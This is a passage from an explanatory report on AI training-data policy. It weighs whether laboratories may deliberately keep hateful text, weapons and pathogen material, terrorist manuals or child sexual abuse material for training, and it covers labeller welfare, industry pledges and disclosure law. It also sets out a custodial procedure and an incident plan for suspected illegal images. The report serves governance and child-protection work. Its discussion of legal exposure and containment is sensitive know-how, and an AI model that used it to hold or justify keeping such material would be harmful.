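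People who write hateful posts have claims too, though weaker ones. They wrote for a forum, not for a company's training set, and someone who posted racist jokes at 15 may be ashamed of them at 30. Removing names and other identifying details would address most of this complaint. A person who quoted abuse to condemn it has a stronger complaint if the developer labels the quotation as hate speech. The complicity argument is weak here, since most hateful posts are not crimes and storing them privately rewards nobody.

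Weapons information usually depicts no one, so the main ethical question is whether a model trained on it will help someone hurt other people. But technical data can also come from experiments that harmed people. BBC Science Focus' *Forbidden medicine* describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency considered using Nazi experiments on phosgene, a poisonous industrial gas, to assess the risk to communities near chemical plants. The Nazis had obtained the data by gassing French prisoners, most of whom died. The agency dropped the idea after protests, even though it wanted to protect the public. A developer who finds records like these in a weapons dataset would have to consider the people who died as well as the danger of misuse.

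### The people who label and review the material

In late 2021, OpenAI hired the outsourcing company Sama to label abusive text for a classifier that would help keep such text out of ChatGPT's answers and future training data. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that the Kenyan employees doing this work took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. They read graphic descriptions of child sexual abuse, torture and suicide. Employees said they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said it was 70. One man described recurring visions after reading a passage about a child. Sama said it offered counselling, but employees told *Time* that the sessions were rare and unhelpful.

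Sama also began collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI. According to *Time*, a sample of 1,400 images included some that Sama had categorised as child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. Sama ended its work for OpenAI months early. In 2023 several of the workers petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate their working conditions.

Unlike the children in abuse images, these workers agreed to do the job. But their agreement counts for much less if the employer did not tell them what they would read, or if they could not stop without losing their income. The classifier they built protected millions of ChatGPT users. That benefit is a reason to treat them well and does not excuse low pay or poor psychological care.

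Social media moderators have won some compensation through settlements. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to more than 11,000 current and former American moderators, with at least $1,000 for each and more for those with a diagnosis such as post-traumatic stress disorder. It also agreed to mute videos by default and show them in black and white. YouTube settled a similar case for about $4.3 million in 2022. Because both cases settled, neither court decided whether the work had caused the moderators' illnesses.

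Evidence for the link has since grown. In 2024 a psychiatrist in Nairobi reported diagnosing PTSD, usually severe, in 144 former Facebook moderators who had worked for Sama. All of them were suing, and the report had no comparison group, so the diagnoses do not show how common PTSD is among moderators generally. In a survey by Ruth Spence and colleagues, moderators who more often saw distressing material reported more psychological distress and secondary trauma, which is trauma from exposure to other people's suffering, though supportive colleagues seemed to help.

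Some ways of reducing exposure are simple. In a 2019 experiment with working reviewers at Google, showing images in greyscale significantly reduced their emotional effect, but blurring them completely made the job difficult. In 2020, Anubrata Das and colleagues let reviewers uncover only the parts of a blurred image they needed to see, which reduced their exposure without making them slower or less accurate. Kale and colleagues warn that companies may have little incentive to take part in studies of such measures for people who test AI models.

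Blurring doesn't help someone who has to read a passage to label it. A developer can instead let a language model do most of the labelling, as Maini and colleagues did, and have people check a small sample. This greatly weakens the case for having workers do what Sama's employees did, though someone still has to read the hardest examples.

Better detectors can also protect workers by reducing the number of images they have to view, which Ballin and colleagues note is one motive for automating the work. But the workers who benefit may not be the ones who labelled the training data, so less exposure in future does not replace care and fair pay for labellers now. Automation also cannot replace every reviewer. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's survivors' report recommends that platforms have enough human moderators to review and respond to the content they host. *The mental health of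 officials who regularly examine child sexual abuse material* explains that police also have to examine images carefully to identify victims and suspects and to decide which laws an offender has broken.

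## Rules a laboratory could adopt

AI companies have made many public promises to keep CSAM out of their training data, but they have published very little about when they would deliberately include harmful material. A laboratory that wants a rule for this has to write most of it itself.

### What companies have promised

The main industry pledge is a set of child-safety principles that Thorn (2024) published with All Tech Is Human. Ten companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to it in April 2024, and an eleventh joined that July. The companies promised to avoid data sources known to contain child sexual abuse material, remove any they find in their training data, and report confirmed cases. They also promised to address the risk of training image, video and audio generators on depictions of children alongside adult sexual content. Meta (2024) added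 that it would apply the principles "as appropriate".

The pledge covers "child sexual exploitation material" as well as illegal images. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (Thorn and All Tech Is Human, 2024) defines this material to include grooming messages and text that promotes sexual interest in children. American developers can often hold such text lawfully, but a company that made the pledge would break it by deliberately leaving the text in a chatbot's training data.

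Thorn and All Tech Is Human tell developers to exclude abuse material before preparing data for "training your generative models". Their chapter on development has no rule about keeping such material to train a detector. They are unlikely to have meant to forbid this, since Thorn trains its own classifier on CSAM through NCMEC. They also acknowledge that cleaning a dataset too heavily could make a model worse at unrelated tasks, but they don't suggest keeping harmful material to prevent this.

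The same chapter advises developers to write down which training data they allow. Anthropic lists such a policy among the measures it is working towards. A written policy would be the natural place for a rule on deliberately including harmful content.

The companies did promise to learn from harmful material in one way, by using safety test results in later training. Google's *Progress update* (2025) describes more than 19,000 prompts written to test its models for child-safety failures. A developer that turns such a prompt into a refusal example adds a harmful request to the training data for a safety reason. Hardly anyone objects to this mild form of deliberate inclusion.

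### How companies say they filter

*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) collected companies' own accounts of their progress, which Thorn did not audit. Meta said it filters every dataset except those that people have fully reviewed and those from platforms with standard protections against CSAM. It judges a platform partly by whether the platform publicly claims to have these protections. That is a weak test, and the researchers who used NudeNet may have made a similar mistake by assuming that a published dataset was clean.

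Mistral AI, a French developer, said it removes all nudity from its image data. Portnoff and Simpson point out that sexualised images of children do not always contain nudity, so this filter could miss some. Google uses both hash matching and classifiers. In July 2026 Anthropic said it applies CSAM filters to "some of our datasets", without explaining how it handles the rest.

Runway, which makes video generators, has a stricter policy than the pledge requires. McDowell (2026) writes in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that the company does not train its models on sexual content involving minors or adults.

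### What OpenAI wants the law to allow

OpenAI says in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) that it removes CSAM from training data to prevent its models from learning to produce it. It also describes the ban on testing models with CSAM, even simulated CSAM, as an obstacle to checking its safeguards.

OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) asks American states for a safe harbour for good-faith detection, reporting, preservation of evidence, safety research and testing. The proposal also covers efforts to "develop child protection technologies", which could arguably include training a detector on CSAM. But it does not mention keeping abuse images for training, and it would exclude negligent, reckless or unlawful conduct.

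OpenAI also wants states to make clear that attempting to generate CSAM is a crime even if a model refuses. Without a safe harbour, that change could put honest testers at greater legal risk, since their job is to make such attempts.

OpenAI asks Congress for legal protection for testing image generators, but not for developing detectors. If states adopted its proposal and Congress did only what OpenAI asked, a company that trained a detector on CSAM could still face federal charges.

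The Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against online child abuse, offers advice that companies can follow under current law. Its guide, *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), recommends testing with lawful substitutes where direct tests would be illegal, and deciding in advance what to do if a test produces illegal content anyway. It also warns against judging a company by its number of failures, because 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts is a far higher failure rate than 500 in ten million. The guide does not cover keeping harmful material for training.

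### What developers must disclose

California's training-data transparency law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover the sources, how the datasets serve the system's purpose, whether they contain personal information, and whether and why the developer cleaned or modified them. Developers do not specifically have to disclose whether they kept hateful or dangerous material, so a company could probably describe several million 4chan posts as text from public forums.

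In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, based on a template from the European Commission. They have to list the web domains that supplied the most crawled content and describe in general terms how they avoided or removed illegal content. They don't have to explain why they kept harmful content that is lawful. A large crawl of a racist forum might therefore appear in the list of domains, but readers could not tell from the summary whether the developer had kept it deliberately.

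Neither rule normally applies to a classifier that only labels content, because it is neither a generative system nor a general-purpose model. Yet the case for using harmful training data is strongest for these classifiers.

A laboratory could go beyond both laws by adding a paragraph to its public summary that names each category of harmful material it kept and explains why. This would let outsiders know what to test for without helping anyone find the material.

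### Three possible policies

A laboratory could exclude harmful material by default, include it under controlled conditions, or hold whatever is lawful and control the model's outputs instead.

The best argument for exclusion is that mistakes are hard to reverse once a model has learned from the data. Exclusion also suits a small company that cannot judge every dataset individually, and it gives an open-weight model some protection after release. The main drawback is that filters also remove harmless text, especially text from minorities. In Maini and colleagues' experiments, training only on the safest text made models less safe, so a developer would need to replace some of what it removed with rewritten text.

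Controlled inclusion, in which a laboratory approves harmful data case by case, fits the experimental evidence better because the benefit depends heavily on the material and the model. Toxic posts made a small language model easier to steer away from toxicity, while unsafe pictures made an image generator worse. Under this policy, a laboratory can train a classifier on hateful posts without training a chatbot on them. However, reviewing each request takes time and expertise, and approval may become a formality if the people who want the data also do the reviewing.

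Supporters of controlling outputs can argue that what a model does harms people, rather than what a company stores. Legislatures have already decided which files are too dangerous to hold, and a company has less authority than they do to decide which lawful ideas a model should never encounter. A developer can also correct a bad output filter within hours, but a gap in pretraining may last until the next model. Vaccine researchers and other defenders would keep access to knowledge they need, though the policy fails if the developer loses control of the model.

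All three policies rule out CSAM in an ordinary company's training data, so they do not disagree about lawfulness. Each pair disagrees mainly about a different premise of the inclusion argument:

| Policies | Main disagreement | Question between them |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion and controlled inclusion | Necessity | Does any harmful material do something that a substitute cannot? |
| Exclusion and output control | Containment | Can safeguards reliably control what a model has learned? |
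| Controlled inclusion and output control | No wrong to others | Does a developer owe anyone a justification for using lawful material? |

The last disagreement is over whether storing lawful but harmful material can wrong anyone. It is easily mistaken for a dispute about necessity, but a developer has to show that the material is necessary only if there is some objection to using it. A developer who stores a lawful racist post has nothing to justify if doing so wrongs nobody, but needs a better reason than legal permission if it can wrong the woman the post abuses by name.

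### A procedure for controlled inclusion

A laboratory that chooses controlled inclusion could require seven safeguards before using any harmful dataset. No law imposes this procedure as a whole, and following it would not be a defence to a criminal charge. Each part adapts an existing rule or practice:

| Safeguard | What the laboratory would do | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Written purpose | Name the material, the model and the improvement it expects | The EU's "true purpose" test for publishing terrorist content |
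| Test of substitutes | Try rewritten, artificial or redacted material first | The AI Act's permission to use sensitive data only if other data would not work |
| Legal sign-off | Get approval for every country where anyone will store or open the files | The University of Edinburgh's advance approval for research on terrorist material |
| Custodian | Make one person or outside body responsible for access, and log every use | American rules requiring police vendors to list employees with access to CSAM |
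| Separation | Keep the data, and any model trained on it, apart from released models | OpenAI's private versions of gpt-oss, trained to be dangerous |
| Expiry date | Delete the files on a fixed date unless someone makes a new case for them | The AI Act's duty to delete sensitive data after correcting a bias |
| Incident plan | Decide who can stop training, who investigates and who reports | The Tech Coalition's advice to testers |

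Legal sign-off has to come before anyone downloads the material, because even testing it against a substitute may require possessing it. The written purpose should also state what result would make the laboratory stop using the material. For example, a team could agree to discard racist posts unless training on them reduces toxic output by a set amount more than training on rewritten versions does. Setting that figure in advance makes it harder to justify the data afterwards with whichever test happened to improve. Someone outside the project should decide whether to discard the data.

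A laboratory could base its incident plan on OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, which advises companies that use OpenAI's services to write down who reviews reports, how to escalate urgent cases, and who can decide what happens next. It also recommends training and support for reviewers. The advice is for products with users, so a laboratory would have to add steps for tracing a file through its datasets and models.

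### Five worked cases

The table applies the five premises to five requests a laboratory might receive. Italics mark the premise most likely to decide each case.

| Request | Benefit | Necessity | Lawfulness in the US and Britain | Containment | No wrong to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist forum text in pretraining | Shown in a small model | *Unproven* | Generally lawful to hold in both | Possible for a closed model, weak for an open-weight one | Some risk to named people and targeted groups |
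| A terrorist manual for a moderation model | Plausible | Plausible for a few examples | *Usually lawful in the US, a crime in Britain without a reasonable excuse* | Possible with restricted access | Main risk is a leak |
| Pathogen papers for a classifier | Likely | Partial, since artificial questions may do much of the work | Generally lawful in both if published | *Possible if the dataset stays out of other models* | Main risk is misuse |
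| CSAM for a detector | Likely | Weak for a company that can use a custodian | *A crime for most companies in both* | Plausible only at a specialist body | Serious complaint from victims |
| A suspected illegal image in a dataset already in use | None shown | None shown | *Probably a crime in both to keep it knowingly, outside narrow exceptions* | Already in doubt | Serious complaint if it shows real abuse |

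A laboratory considering racist forum text for pretraining should first run the comparison missing from existing research. It could train two small models on equal amounts of text, one on the original posts and the other on recontextualised versions, and then give both the same safety training. It should also retrain both on something harmless and test them without safeguards. If the recontextualised posts work about as well, the originals are unnecessary and should be excluded.

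If the originals do clearly better, the laboratory could use them in a closed model. An open-weight release would need separate approval. Publishing the dataset in Britain could be an offence if the posts were likely to stir up racial hatred, and data protection law applies if anyone is identifiable. Lawyers should check both points before collection starts.

A senior staff member can act as custodian of the files, and annotators should remove usernames and the names of targets. The files should have an expiry date, but deleting them will not change the trained model. The approval should therefore cover only one model, and its successor should need a new decision. The incident plan should cover unexpectedly toxic outputs and the discovery of personal data or illegal images among the posts.

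If a laboratory wants to train a moderation model on a terrorist manual, its written purpose should be to detect altered manuals. Hash matching can already catch exact copies of a known manual, but a classifier might also catch rewritten ones. The laboratory should first try training on a manual with the quantities and crucial steps removed. Synthetic data generated from written rules, which Anthropic uses to train some of its classifiers, might also work. But a synthetic manual with accurate instructions would be as dangerous as a real one, and possibly as legally risky to hold in Britain.

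If neither substitute is good enough, an American team could usually keep the original file. A British team should first find a university or police partner and record its excuse for having the file before anyone opens it. A company with offices in both countries could keep the file on American servers and block access from Britain, but it should ask a lawyer whether its British staff could still be liable.

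The custodian should give only named annotators access to the manual and log each viewing. The laboratory should keep the manual out of the company's chatbot, and the moderation model should return a label without quoting the text. The laboratory should delete its copy when the project ends, because its legal excuse for having it may end then too. It should also set out in its incident plan who cuts off access and who calls the lawyers if the manual leaks or reaches an unauthorised office.

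A laboratory training a classifier on pathogen papers will probably find most of the papers it needs in public journals. The legal risk comes from exceptions, such as unpublished methods, which can fall under American export rules, or a practical weapons guide, which can fall under Britain's terrorism law. The lawyers should therefore review unusual items instead of approving the whole collection by its title.

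A laboratory testing substitutes for harmful training data should compare three classifiers, one trained on artificial questions, one on published papers, and one on both. All three training sets should also include harmless biology papers, because a classifier trained only on dangerous examples may block vaccine researchers too.

If experts rank 10,000 papers by how much they would help someone make a weapon, the ranking could save an attacker months of reading, even if the papers are public. The custodian should store the ranking separately from the papers and restrict access to it. Engineers should also keep the collection out of shared storage that other teams use for pretraining data, or a later chatbot may learn from it by accident. The laboratory can use the classifier in a product, but it should keep the ranking private and retire it when experts replace it. Its incident plan should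 classify a leak of the ranking as a security emergency.

An ordinary company should refuse a request to train a detector on CSAM, because it could face prosecution in either country. Even an American platform that trained only on images it had reported would be relying on an untested reading of the preservation rules.

The purpose could be legitimate, so the company should look for a way to get the detector without the images. OpenAI uses Thorn's classifier to check users' uploads for new CSAM. Google offers partners a free tool that sorts images by how likely they are to contain abuse. Since October 2024, the tool has accepted information derived from an image in place of the image. If no existing tool is suitable, the company can send its training program to a hotline or police force that agrees to run it.

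Once a hotline takes over, the deciding question is whether the training wrongs the victims. The hotline should consult survivors' groups, publish what it is doing, and explain how survivors can object. It could also compare the detector with one trained on lawful pictures that combines age estimation and nudity detection. Lawyers would still need to confirm the hotline's authority and approve the transfer of the finished detector. The hotline should keep the images and the embeddings away from the company's released models, set a date for deleting the training copies, and agree on a plan for leaks.

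**A suspected illegal image in a dataset already in use.** The laboratory did not choose this image, and has no written safety purpose or tested benefit to support keeping it. Its incident plan should begin with the first alert:

1. Stop training on the affected files and block all copying and access.
2. Tell the named incident lead and legal adviser, without opening or forwarding the image.
3. Let an authorised specialist verify it, by hash matching where possible.
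4. Report it to NCMEC in the United States, or to the police or the IWF in Britain, with its source and any hash.
5. Preserve only what the law requires or allows, and remove every other copy, including backups.
6. Warn the dataset's curators and list every model trained on it.

In the United States, the steps after verification depend on the type of company. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* notes that American platforms have a duty to report. A laboratory that runs no public service may have neither this duty nor the legal protection that comes with it, so its lawyer should contact NCMEC or the police immediately.

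In Britain, once a laboratory has been alerted to an image, it can no longer use the defence that it had not seen the image and had no reason to suspect it was illegal. Reporting the file is probably a legitimate reason to possess it briefly, but improving a detector is a much riskier reason to keep it.

An alert may well be false, as nearly all of Amazon's were. The laboratory can easily remove suspicious files, but it should tell investigators when only an automated scan has identified them. Amazon has since added filters to reduce false alarms and promised to include more detail in future reports.

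A hotline or a small authorised team should hold the image, and the preserved copy should have a deletion date set by law. The laboratory does not need to test substitutes, because it has no reason to train on the image.

If a model has already learned from the image, the laboratory should also pause any planned release and use lawful tests to check for related abilities. For an image generator, Thorn and All Tech Is Human suggest testing separately whether it can produce adult sexual content and whether it can produce realistic images of children, because it might combine the two. If a model fails their safety assessment and the developer cannot retrain or repair it, they recommend offering it only as a hosted service, where the developer can filter prompts and prevent downloads. Retraining without the image is the better remedy for a generator.
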